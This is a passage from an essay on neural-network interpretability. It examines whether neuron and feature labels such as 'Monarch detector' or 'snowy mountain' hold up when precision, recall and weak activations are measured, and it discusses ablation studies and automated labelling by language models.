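| Strong firing | 100 | 95 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Any firing | 110,000 | 700 | 0.6% | 70% |

The first row supports calling the neuron a "detector" in the sense that strong firing is a reliable sign of the concept. But 905 of the 1,000 crops that show the concept don't make the neuron fire strongly.

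The second row supports the claim that the concept usually makes the neuron fire at all, since 70% of the crops with the concept do so, compared with 11% of the others. But treating every positive activation as a detection would be wrong 109,300 times out of 110,000. Firing is still slight evidence of the concept, as it raises the chance that a crop contains it from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Neither row supports the claim that nothing else makes the neuron fire. It would also be a mistake to present the neuron as an excellent detector by quoting the 95% precision alongside the 70% recall. The figures come from different thresholds, and nothing in the table suggests that any single threshold achieves both.

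### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues made this kind of comparison on real units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For these, they recorded the activations of 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and, in the next two layers, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. They scored each unit for ImageNet categories using several measures. These measures can diverge widely, as they do for unit 1199 of fc6, which looks like a Monarch butterfly detector.

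| Measure | What it records | Unit fc6.1199 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Localist selectivity | Whether every Monarch activates the unit more than every other image does | No |
| Precision in the top 60 | Share of the 60 strongest images that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity | How far the mean activation for Monarchs exceeds the mean for other images | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of Monarchs above the strongest image of anything else | At most 0.08 |
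| Maximum informedness | Recall minus the share of other images above the threshold, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

No unit in any of the three layers passed the localist test. The highest recall at perfect precision in the study was 0.08, for another Monarch unit, fc7.255. At least one non-Monarch image activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did, although the unit's precision among its top images was 0.97.

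Precision among the top images is misleading because it covers so few images. Of the 1,241 Monarchs, 59 were in the top 60 for fc6.1199, a recall of about 5%. This low recall is weak evidence against the label, because even a perfect detector could have placed only 60 Monarchs there. The recall at perfect precision is much stronger evidence, because a perfect detector would score 1. One mislabelled photograph near the top can sharply lower this score, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to show something else.

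At the other extreme, where any firing counts, recall is 94%, since fc6.1199 stayed at zero for 72 Monarch images. But roughly 120,000 images made it fire in total, so precision is about 1%. The real unit is therefore quite like the invented one, with high precision when it fires strongly and high recall when any firing counts.

Class-conditional mean activity misleads for a different reason. With μ_A as the mean activation for the category and μ_B as the mean for all other images, the score is

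(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

The Monarchs' mean was 39.2, so a score of 0.92 implies a mean (μ_B) of about 1.6 for everything else. The unit's activation was zero for more than 80% of all images, and those zeros lower μ_B even if some of the remaining images activate the unit strongly. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The unit with the highest score in any hidden layer, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 among its top 100 images. Another unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", which is hard to reconcile with being selective for either.

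Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the best-informedness threshold for the top-scoring unit, which also responded to Monarchs, were false alarms. They define the false-alarm rate as the share of non-Monarchs above the threshold, but the 99% is the share of images above the threshold that aren't Monarchs, which is one minus precision. With an informedness of 0.91, their counts imply at most about 98%, which hardly changes the point. Precision at a low threshold is low partly because Monarchs are rare. They make up only 0.17% of the images, so even a unit that fired for every Monarch and for just one in a hundred other images would have 85% false alarms by this measure.

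Another limitation is that the researchers could only test ImageNet's categories. They suggest that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. If so, "Monarch detector" is a bad label, but a label for those features might have much better precision and recall. The results are good evidence that these units don't detect whole object categories, and weaker evidence that they don't detect anything nameable.

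Pictures made by optimization weren't a reliable guide to what activates a unit either. Volunteers looked at a panel of 100 such pictures for each unit and said whether they showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of the conv5 units and 3.1% of the fc6 units. Even for these units, the name people gave matched the category of the most activating photograph only 34% of the time in conv5 and 23% in fc6. For one conv5 unit, people saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest mean activity was "monitor".

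Network Dissection gave one unit the highest score for buses among the InceptionV1 units that Gale and colleagues examined. None of the 100 images that activated this unit most strongly showed a bus, although its mean activation was about three times as high for buses as for other images. So top examples can also miss a concept that activates a unit fairly strongly on average.

The researchers acknowledge that what should count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, hits should outnumber both misses and false alarms, which means recall and precision are both above 50%. The invented neuron fails this standard at both of its thresholds.

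### Why the curve detector has no recall figure

The Circuits researchers weighted their hand-labelled sample for 3b:379 by how common each activation level is. After weighting, most of the crops labelled as curves were ones on which the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling error and the rarity of curves, so they expected labelling errors to dominate the recall and published no precision-recall curve.

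The statistical argument is correct. Suppose someone labels all the crops in the invented dataset and wrongly marks 1% of those without the concept as containing it. That adds 9,990 false cases to the 1,000 real ones, and the neuron fires on 1,093 of the false cases. Measured recall for any firing falls from the true 70% to 16% (1,793 out of 10,990). Precision for strong firing barely changes, because only five of the 100 crops that make the neuron fire strongly lack the concept and so could be wrongly marked.

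Sampling equal numbers from each band of activation makes this worse. If a band held a tenth of the roughly 940 million positions in the dataset and contributed 50 crops, each crop would stand for about 1.9 million positions. One faint line mistaken for a curve could then outweigh every clear curve at the top of the range.

The researchers had a sound reason not to plot recall from those labels, but that isn't a reason to believe that recall is high. We would see the same data if the neuron really did miss most curves. A second labeller could have helped to separate the two explanations by checking the supposed curves from the lowest bands. Even a wide range for recall would have been more informative than no estimate.

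The drawn curves give only partial evidence of recall, because they don't show what share of the curves in photographs make the neuron fire. That share hardly matters for the claim that strong firing means a curve is present, but it is needed to support the claim that curves usually make the neuron fire. Testing the second claim would also require deciding in advance which faint or badly angled curves count.

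### The neuron labelled "snowy mountain"

Some recent work does measure how often the labelled concept activates a neuron. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled the 64 neurons in a late layer of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, after training it to recognize ten kinds of scene. Their method works as follows:

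1. Put images that reach at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation in a positive set, and those at or below 20% in a negative set.
2. Use a program to search a concept hierarchy derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the positive set and not the negative one.
3. Search Google Images for that description and run the results through the network.
4. Confirm the label if at least 80% of these target images activate the neuron.

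For neuron 0, the program produced the label "snowy mountain". In the confirmation step, 95% of the target images activated the neuron, so the label passed. But 52.57% of the non-target images, which the researchers had found by searching for other labels, also activated it. Labels for 32 of the 64 neurons passed.

The meaning of these percentages depends on what counts as activating the neuron. Sen Sarma and colleagues write only that an image "reliably activates" it, and the 80% in step 4 is a share of images, not a level of activation. The activation threshold was almost certainly zero, and it can't have been the 80%-of-maximum threshold from step 1. In a separate test on held-out images, 53% of non-target images activated neuron 0, yet the median activation across all non-target images was 0.23, compared with 5.99 for target images. The threshold therefore can't have been above 0.23.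 Across all 32 neurons, the non-target median is above zero exactly when more than half of the non-target images count as activating.

Earlier work from the same group supports this reading. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) explicitly defines activation as at least 80% of the maximum, which is 8.72 for a neuron labelled "cross walk". It reports that 91% of the neuron's held-out target images reached this level, but that their median activation was only 4.13. Both figures cannot be correct. A follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), reprints some of the original percentages under the heading "> 0".

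The 95% for "snowy mountain" is therefore recall for any firing, which is the easiest kind to get. The precision depends on how common snowy mountains are. If a share π of images contains the concept, r is the recall and f is the share of other images that activate the neuron, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With recall r = 0.95 and false-positive rate f = 0.53, precision is about 17% if one image in ten shows a snowy mountain and about 2% if one in a hundred does. Some non-target images probably showed snowy mountains, since another label was "snow, mountain", but that was only one of more than twenty searches, so it can explain only a few of the 53 percentage points.

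The confirmation rule does not use f, so a neuron that fired for every image would pass with any label. The researchers also ran a statistical test, which 29 of the 32 neurons passed, but it shows only that target images tend to produce higher activations, not that a given activation identifies the concept. Five of the 32 neurons fell below the 80% standard on the held-out images, though each label had only about 20 target images, so one or two images could change the result.

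The label "snowy mountain" may be quite good at a higher threshold, since the median activation is 5.99 for target images and 0.23 for non-target images. The percentages don't show this because they count an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 6. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) repeated the procedure with a retrained network. "Snowy mountain" again reached 95% for target images, with 54% for non-target images, but only 25 of the 64 neurons passed.

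Testing recall can at least rule out bad labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in ResNet-18 whose high-activation images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When the two labels were tested, the activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second. The top images alone would have given little reason to prefer either label.

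The 2024 follow-up comes closest to a full comparison, because it reports non-target firing at several thresholds. For a neuron labelled "building", 72% of non-target images activated the neuron at least slightly, 40% activated it above a fifth of the maximum, 12% above two fifths and 2% above three fifths. This suggests that stronger firing is better evidence of a building, but only if the share of building images above each threshold falls more slowly.

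Dalal and colleagues treat the non-target rate, f, as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance is one minus precision. For a neuron labelled "buffet", they conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections above a fifth of the maximum activation are wrong, because 12.4% of non-target images exceed that threshold. Only 84% of buffet images activate the neuron at all, so at most 84% can exceed the threshold. If one image in a hundred shows a buffet, about 94% of the detections would be wrong.

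## How much weak activations count

At a low threshold, AlexNet's unit fc6.1199 fires for about a hundred other images for every image of a Monarch butterfly. How much this counts against the label "Monarch detector" depends on premise 6, that the strong activations are the ones that matter in the network.

### Interference or evidence

The best argument that weak activations are mostly noise rests on the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a layer has 250 neurons and represents 1,000 concepts, each as its own direction. A 250-dimensional space can't hold 1,000 perpendicular directions, so they overlap slightly. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value. If one concept is present at a strength of 50, it changes the reading for an unrelated concept by about 3. A reading of 3 is therefore almost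 no evidence that the second concept is in the image, though a reading of 50 is strong evidence.

Later neurons can filter out much of this interference, because a negative constant in a neuron's sum keeps its output at zero until its inputs are large enough. On this view, a label that covered every weak activation would mostly describe side effects of how the network stores information. The lowest bands that La Rosa and colleagues examined fit this view well, since nearly all of them got the same sort of label as bands in an untrained network.

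The opposing argument is that nothing in the network marks a weak activation as noise. The next layer adds it to its sum like any other, and training adjusts the weights based on the activations that occur, most of which are weak, so the network has probably learned to use them. The East Africa neuron in CLIP, which responds at medium strength to people's ethnicity, is a plausible example.

One way to test these views is to set all the weak activations to zero. If the weak activations are interference, the network should do about as well as before, or slightly better. If later layers rely on them, the network should do worse.

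### Counting firings and adding them up

The Circuits researchers had to consider how much weak activations count when they studied the curve detector 3b:379, because it rarely fires strongly. They used two measures. The first is the probability density p(a), which shows how common each activation level a is. When they split a plot of p(a) by their hand-labelled classes, the strong activations were too rare to see. Someone looking only at this plot could reasonably doubt that the neuron is a curve detector.

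But p(a) treats a barely positive activation as just as important as an extremely strong one, and gives most of its weight to cases in which the neuron doesn't fire. The researchers therefore also plotted a·p(a), the contribution of each level to the neuron's expected value:

E[a] = ∫ a · p(a) da

This measure weights each activation in proportion to its size. The researchers suggested it as an approximation of how much each activation level affects the neuron's output and, through that, the rest of the network. Curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the weighted total.

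It is easiest to see how the two measures differ with the exponential formula that roughly describes 3b:379. Suppose that 110,000 of 1,000,000 crops activate a neuron and that the average activation among those 110,000 is m. The number of crops above k times m is 110,000 · e⁻ᵏ. This equals ten when k = ln 11,000, so the ten strongest crops lie above about 9.3m. The share of the total activation that comes from above km is

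∫ₖ^∞ x e⁻ˣ dx = (1 + k) e⁻ᵏ

| Crops included | Activation above | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ten strongest | 9.3m | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| The strongest 1% | 4.6m | 1% | 5.6% |
| The strongest 10% | 2.3m | 10% | 33% |
| The strongest 19% | 1.7m | 19% | 50% |
| All above the average | m | 37% | 74% |
| The strongest half | 0.7m | 50% | 85% |

These figures give both sides some support. The weaker half of the firings supplies only 15% of total activation, so a label could ignore the very weakest and lose little by this measure. But the ten crops researchers usually look at supply less than a thousandth. The curve a·p(a) peaks at a = m, so quite ordinary activations contribute more than those at any other level.

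Squaring the activations before summing them would give strong ones more weight. The strongest 1% would then supply 16% of the total, but the ten strongest crops would still supply only about 0.5%.

### The other 45 percent

The Circuits researchers attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and misfiring on noisy images. They may be right, but that is a large share to attribute to those two causes.

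The unexplained part can't all come from barely positive activations. In the exponential case, activations below 1.5m add up to about 45% of the total, so even if no crop below that level contained a curve, the unexplained part would include activations well above the average. As long as curves don't become rarer at higher activations, between 45% and 78% of the neuron's firings would be on crops that the labeller put in neither curve class. The share would be 45% if curves were equally common at every level, and 78% if all the crops without curves had the lowest activations.

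Labelling error could account for much of this, since many of these crops appeared to have subtle curves in the attribution pictures. The researchers didn't publish a count of such crops. For curves to supply 90% of the total, missed curves would have to supply most of the unexplained activation (35 of the 45 percentage points, or 78%). A labeller who was seeing afterimages of curves could also have made the opposite error and put some crops without curves into the 55%.

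Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. If the average activation were about 100, the width of one of the researchers' bins, the four lowest positive bins would supply 91% of the total. With 50 labelled crops in each bin, chance alone could then move the 55% by about seven points in either direction. But the clear curves in the upper bins, which were the easiest to label, would hardly affect the result.

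A different kind of explanation is that the neuron misfires, for example on noisy texture. In that case, the label "curve" correctly describes the neuron's function but not all of its output, and the next layer still receives the activation. Calling the activation a misfire also assumes that detecting curves is the neuron's only function, which is part of what the test was meant to check.

The 45% could easily be a mixture of faint curves, edges and scattered noise rather than a single second concept, and the neuron would be polysemantic only if a second concept recurred. Editing the crops would help to tell these possibilities apart. If blurring the suspected faint curve reduced the activation to zero, the labelling error would be real. If the activation barely changed, something else in the crop caused it.

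### Why neither measure gives influence

Contribution to expected value is a much better guide to influence than probability density, but it assumes that the same amount of activation always has the same effect. The Circuits researchers pointed out that max pooling is one reason this isn't true. In the architecture that Szegedy and colleagues describe, a pooling step comes right after mixed3b and keeps only the highest of the nine values in each 3 by 3 window. If 3b:379 has an activation of 60 at one position and 5 at the next, a window that covers both passes on only the 60. A 5 alone in its window passes through unchanged. So this step discards weak activations around strong ones but keeps isolated weak ones, where a second concept would be most likely to cause trouble.

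The effect of a weak activation also depends on the later neuron's threshold and on what else is in the image. Suppose a later neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 50, and outputs the result if it is positive, and the weight from 3b:379 is 1. If nothing else contributes, an activation of 40 has no effect and an activation of 90 gives an output of 40. If other neurons already contribute 60, even an activation of 3 raises the output from 10 to 13.

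*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) puts this dependence into a formula. It is about setting a sparse autoencoder feature to zero, but the arithmetic is general. If z is the activation and Γ is how sensitive the output is to it, the average effect is

E[zΓ] = E[z] · E[Γ] + Cov(z, Γ)

apart from its sign. The first term is average activation times average sensitivity, and this is the only part that the expected-value measure can capture. The second term is large if the feature tends to fire when the output is especially sensitive to it. The ratio of the second term to the first, ignoring signs, is

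|corr(z, Γ)| · CV(z) · CV(Γ)

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. Rare firing makes CV(z) large. For the exponential neuron that fires in 11% of cases, it is about 4.1. If CV(Γ) is 1, a correlation of only 0.24 between activation and sensitivity makes the second term as large as the first. A neuron can thus matter much more, or much less, than its average activation suggests.

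The expected-value measure also leaves out cases where a neuron stays at zero, but a later neuron may depend on a curve being absent. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect.

### Switching off neurons one at a time

Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded what happened to the network's predictions on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They defined a neuron's impact I on an image as the average of two changes, how much the neuron improves accuracy and how much it reduces the loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. A positive impact means that the neuron helped. They then sorted the images by the neuron's average activation and calculated how much of its total impact came from the strongest share β:

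TI(β) = Σ |I| over the strongest β / Σ |I| over all images

If every image had the same impact, the strongest 10% would account for 10% of the total impact. The last column of the table gives the share of total activation that the strongest images would account for if activations followed an exponential distribution.

| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons | Exponential |
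| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Strongest 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Strongest 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Strongest 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| Strongest half | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

The average over all neurons is close to the exponential column for most rows, which suggests that contribution to expected value isn't a bad approximation. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the average combines layers that behave differently. Strong images matter only slightly more than others in the first layer, while in the last group of layers they matter about as much as in the exponential case, or somewhat more.

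A method that labels a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most strongly therefore uses images that account for about 0.25% of the neuron's impact. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of premise 6, but for two reasons it isn't direct evidence that the network uses weak activations.

Oikarinen and Weng rank whole images by average activation and remove the neuron at every position. An image with a low average can still activate the neuron strongly in one corner, and the measured impact may come from there. They also add up absolute values. If weak activations were pure interference, they would help the prediction on some images and harm it on others by accident, and TI would count both as impact. Adding the impacts with their signs would show whether the neuron helps, on balance, on weakly activating images.

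In an experiment that comes closer to testing labels, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description. Descriptions they had fitted to the whole activation range scored more than three times as high as earlier labels for preserving the network's performance. The gain isn't all due to covering the range, because each of their descriptions can contain up to ten weighted concepts.

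### Masking one band at a time

La Rosa and colleagues used the five bands into which they had sorted each neuron's non-zero activations. In the last layer before the classifier, they masked the activations within one band by setting them to zero, then counted how often the network changed its prediction. They did the same for the top 0.5% of activations, the only ones that Network Dissection uses. La Rosa (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, that if the network relied solely on the highest activations to recognize a concept, masking those should change more predictions than masking lower ones.

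| Activations set to zero | Predictions changed |
| --- | --- |
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Band 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Band 2 | 12.9% |
| Band 3 | 12.3% |
| Band 4 | 11.6% |
| Band 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |

La Rosa and colleagues concluded that the full range of activations affects the network's decisions. The result counts against the claim that only strong activations matter, since even the weakest band, which usually had no specific label, changed nearly one prediction in ten.

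However, the bands are very unequal in size. If the activations were exponential, k-means would put about 45% of them in the weakest band and 2% in the strongest, band 5. The weakest band would supply 12% of the total activation and the strongest 9%. On those figures, masking the strongest band changes more predictions than masking the weakest, even though it removes far fewer activations and less total activation. The top 0.5% row is consistent with this, since it lies inside band 5 and masking the rest of the band changes less than one extra prediction in a hundred. As a group, the weak activations matter about as much as the strong ones, but each strong activation seems to matter much more.

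The experiment lacks a control for this. La Rosa and colleagues could have masked the same number of activations in each band, or the same total activation. They could also have masked activations at random to measure how many predictions change regardless of activation strength. Setting a band to zero while leaving weaker activations in place creates patterns that never occur in normal use, and these unusual patterns may cause some of the changes.

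The table also counts all changed predictions, without showing whether they got better or worse. If band 1 is mostly interference, removing it would change some predictions, but roughly as many might become right as become wrong. If the network uses band 1 as evidence, removing it should lower accuracy. Reporting accuracy in the same experiment could have distinguished the two views with almost no extra work.

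How much weak activations count also depends on the layer. Networks such as ResNet18, which La Rosa and colleagues used for most of their main analysis, average each neuron's activations over all positions before classifying the image, so many weak activations can add up to a large effect. The weakest band might matter less after mixed3b in InceptionV1, where max pooling keeps only the highest value in each window.

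### Interventions in other models

In the language models that Haider and colleagues studied, masking only a concept's range instead of the whole neuron reduced unintended damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in the Llama model. General knowledge scores also mostly held up. This supports treating parts of the range separately, although masking fewer values should do less damage anyway. A fair comparison would mask the same number of values, chosen at random from the same neurons.

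They also compared three ways of choosing which neurons to mask, and ranking neurons by how strongly they activate suppressed the target concept most. This is a small point in favour of strong activations, but it compares different neurons rather than different activation levels within one neuron.

Recent work on sparse autoencoder features mostly addresses related questions, such as whether a feature that fires very often is just noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Some of them lie along directions that have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. Removing one of these, feature 14325, still changed the entropy of the model's output, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. The effect seems to work through a step that rescales the layer's activations by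 their overall size. This is good evidence that frequent firing isn't always noise, but the experiment removed the feature at all strengths, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weak activations.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tested the effect of setting features above or below their natural values in a model that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos. Removing a group of features related to brightness changed the angular error by between 11.6 and 14.8 degrees across autoencoders trained from different random starts. Partial changes in either direction also made the prediction worse, giving a V-shaped error curve, so for these features the exact activation matters, not only whether it is strong. Removing some other features with a clear physical interpretation changed the error by 0.05 degrees or less, which shows that a feature can be easy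 to label and still have almost no effect on the output being measured.

There is also some evidence that weak activations can keep the meaning of strong ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether an intruder could be spotted among examples that activate a feature, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. A person got 65% right on average over 56 features. The researchers drew the activating examples from different tenths of the activation range, and intruders were hardest to spot among the weakest. But for the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lower tenths. This is partly a result of selection if the scores used to choose those features included their weak examples. Still, if their weak activations were pure interference, accuracy should have been near 20%.

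An intruder test shows that people can recognize what weak examples have in common, and a masking test shows whether weak activations affect the network. Running both tests on the same features, with the weak activations masked separately and accuracy as the outcome, would test premise 6 much better than any of these experiments alone.

### A bias that appeared in the middle of the range

Even if strong activations matter most individually, weaker ones can reveal something about the network that the strongest examples don't show. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) set up a test case where they knew the answer in advance. They trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left,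 ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position was a useful but unreliable clue.

They then looked at the output neuron for "square". The six images that activated it most were all large squares, with no sign of the position bias. Of six images drawn at random from near zero, where the output changes sign, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. We would expect this if being on the left counts towards "square". Large squares already activate the neuron so strongly that position makes little difference to which images rank highest.

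With only six images, four or more would have their shape on the left about 10% of the time by chance if a third of all images did. The case is convincing mainly because O'Mahony and colleagues had created the bias themselves, and because comparisons of the network's internal activations also showed traces of position. A researcher who didn't know about the bias would need many more images and would have to compare them with images from other levels.

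O'Mahony and colleagues next tried the idea on photographs. For each class, they took the images with outputs near zero, removed those that seemed mislabelled, grouped the rest with k-means and inspected the groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, one group contained blonde people with short hair and other features that the network associated with men. Blonde men made up only 1% of the training data, and the network had learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour. The researchers then retrained only the final layer on a balanced selection of these images.

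| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

Waterbirds is a dataset in which the background usually, but not always, matches the kind of bird. In both datasets, accuracy on the worst-served group rose a lot, while average accuracy fell somewhat. An earlier method, which also needed no group labels but grouped all the images, reached only 76.2% and 53.7% on the worst-served groups. This suggests that searching only the middle of the range helped, although removing mislabelled images, human inspection and balancing probably helped too.

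The evidence applies most directly to output neurons. When an output neuron's activation is near zero, it is often unclear whether the image belongs to the neuron's class, so difficult and misleading images tend to fall in that part of the range. A hidden neuron such as 3b:379 doesn't classify images, and its weak activations may just be responses to faint curves. O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden layers to future work.

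## Choosing examples when labels are written by machine

Labelling 800 crops is feasible for a single neuron such as 3b:379. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons of the kind researchers usually label, and sparse autoencoders can produce millions of features. Nobody can inspect all of these by hand, so since 2023 researchers have increasingly had language models write the labels. The usual procedure is:

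1. Run a large collection of texts through the network and record each neuron's activations.
2. Choose some texts that activate the neuron and show them to a language model, the explainer, with the activating words marked.
3. Ask the explainer for a short label.
4. Give the label to another model, the simulator, which predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each word of some further texts.
5. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

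Scoring improves on labelling by eye because a label that sounds convincing but doesn't predict the neuron's activations gets a low score. But the researcher chooses texts in both step 2 and step 4. If the activating texts come from the top of the range both times, the score can't show that the label fails at lower activations.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a neuron has one activation per text. Its activation is 8 to 10 for texts about snow, 1 to 7 for texts about dogs, and zero for everything else. The explainer receives only the texts with the highest activations and labels the neuron "snow". The simulator then predicts the right activation for every snow text and zero for all the others.

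| Texts used for scoring | Result for the label "snow" |
| --- | --- |
| Five with an activation of 10 and five at zero | Correlation of 1.00 |
| One at each level from 1 to 10, and ten at zero | Correlation of 0.77 |
| The same 20, counting only whether the neuron fires | 13 of 20 right |

The label misses seven of the ten firings in the second row, yet the correlation is 0.77 because the strong activations dominate it. The label looks much worse in the last row, which uses the same texts, since guessing would get about ten right. Sampling the whole activation range helps with scoring, but the result also depends on the measure used.

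### Five strong texts and five random ones

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They scored each label on ten texts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

The random texts penalize labels that are far too broad. A label such as "common words" would lead the simulator to predict strong activations on random text, where there usually are none. But the random texts barely test the middle of the range. If a neuron fires on one text in a hundred, there is only about a 5% chance that it fires on any of five random texts.

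In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe this design's extra top texts as a way to reduce noise in the score without simulating hundreds of texts per feature, which would take a lot of compute. They also acknowledge that adding these texts introduces bias.

Even on this favourable test, only about 1,700 of the 300,000 labels scored 0.8 or more. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes on the study, the average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147. Bills and colleagues also tried to improve the scores by changing the direction instead of the label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to raise the score, and then repeated the labelling and adjustment. This raised the average in that layer to 0.718. The layer therefore contains directions whose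 top-activating texts are easy to describe, but given the BERT results on random directions, this is only weak evidence that the network uses them.

OpenAI warned in its announcement of the study that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. For each neuron, OpenAI also released top-activating texts, random samples from several quantiles of activation, and a completely random sample. Anyone who doubted a label could therefore check it against weaker activations, which the published score mostly didn't cover.

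### An audit of the best labels

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels chosen at random from the 1,700 or so that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires for the concept and for nothing else, and built two sets of sentences to test it:

- For sentences that should activate the neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence.
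- For unexpected firings, the researchers searched a large corpus for words that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and excluded the bad ones.

On average, only 64% of the sentences that fitted a neuron's label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated it fitted the label. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall respectively, because they treat the label as a predictor of the neuron's activity. Treating the neuron as a detector of what the label describes would swap the two terms.

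A neuron labelled "days of the week" shows both kinds of error. It fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another neuron, labelled "color-related words", fired for "violet" but not for "magenta".

The original score could easily miss such errors. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that fires only for "2000" but whose label also covers "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two years. Random sampling is a poor way to find errors involving rare words. The audit found them by using sentences written to contain those words.

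These are bad results for labels that were supposed to be among the best 0.6%, but they don't mean the labels were useless. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the combined score for the two kinds of error was 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. Bills and colleagues had also claimed only that a score above 0.8 means the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. A label can meet that standard and still fail when every firing counts. The 50% figure also depends on how the test was built, and would be different in ordinary text, where most of the labelled concepts are much rarer.

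The combined score correlated at only 0.1 with GPT-4's original score. This is weaker evidence against the original score than it looks, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and restricting the range tends to lower a correlation. The audit doesn't show whether a label that scored 0.8 is better than one that scored 0.2, though it probably is.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play a causal role in representing the concepts in their labels. In one test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers give a neuron the value it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They found no evidence that neurons played this causal role. A single neuron might fail such a test because the network spreads the concept over many neurons, so they also tested groups with similar labels.

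### Even bands and quantiles

One remedy is to choose examples from the whole activation range, which researchers do in at least two ways. One way is to use even bands of activation, like the ten intervals in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. People inspected these examples rather than having a machine write labels from them. The paper shows one sparse autoencoder feature for each of the five early layers and reports that all five are quite interpretable across the range.

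This is encouraging, but it covers five chosen features, with no blind labelling and no score. The paper is, by its own description, a very early report, and it includes no systematic test of whether its examples are typical. To save computation, the autoencoders were also trained on positions sampled in proportion to the size of their activations, so parts of images with small activations had less influence on which features emerged. These features therefore most need a systematic check at their weakest activations.

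Language model researchers have mostly used quantiles instead. Each quantile bin contains the same number of firings, however wide its range of activations. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of sparse autoencoders in a small language model, showed examples from different quantiles to the explainer, and Paulo and colleagues adopted the practice from that study. In 2024, Anthropic had a language model rate how closely each text was related to the description of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (completely related). A rating for each text is more useful than one overall correlation because a researcher can sort the ratings by activation and see where the label stops fitting.

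Even bands and quantiles both cover the whole range but give very different samples. Suppose a neuron's activations follow the exponential formula that roughly describes 3b:379, and its maximum is 17 times its average when firing. If the range is divided into ten even bands, each spans 1.7 times that average, and the lowest contains 82% of all firings.

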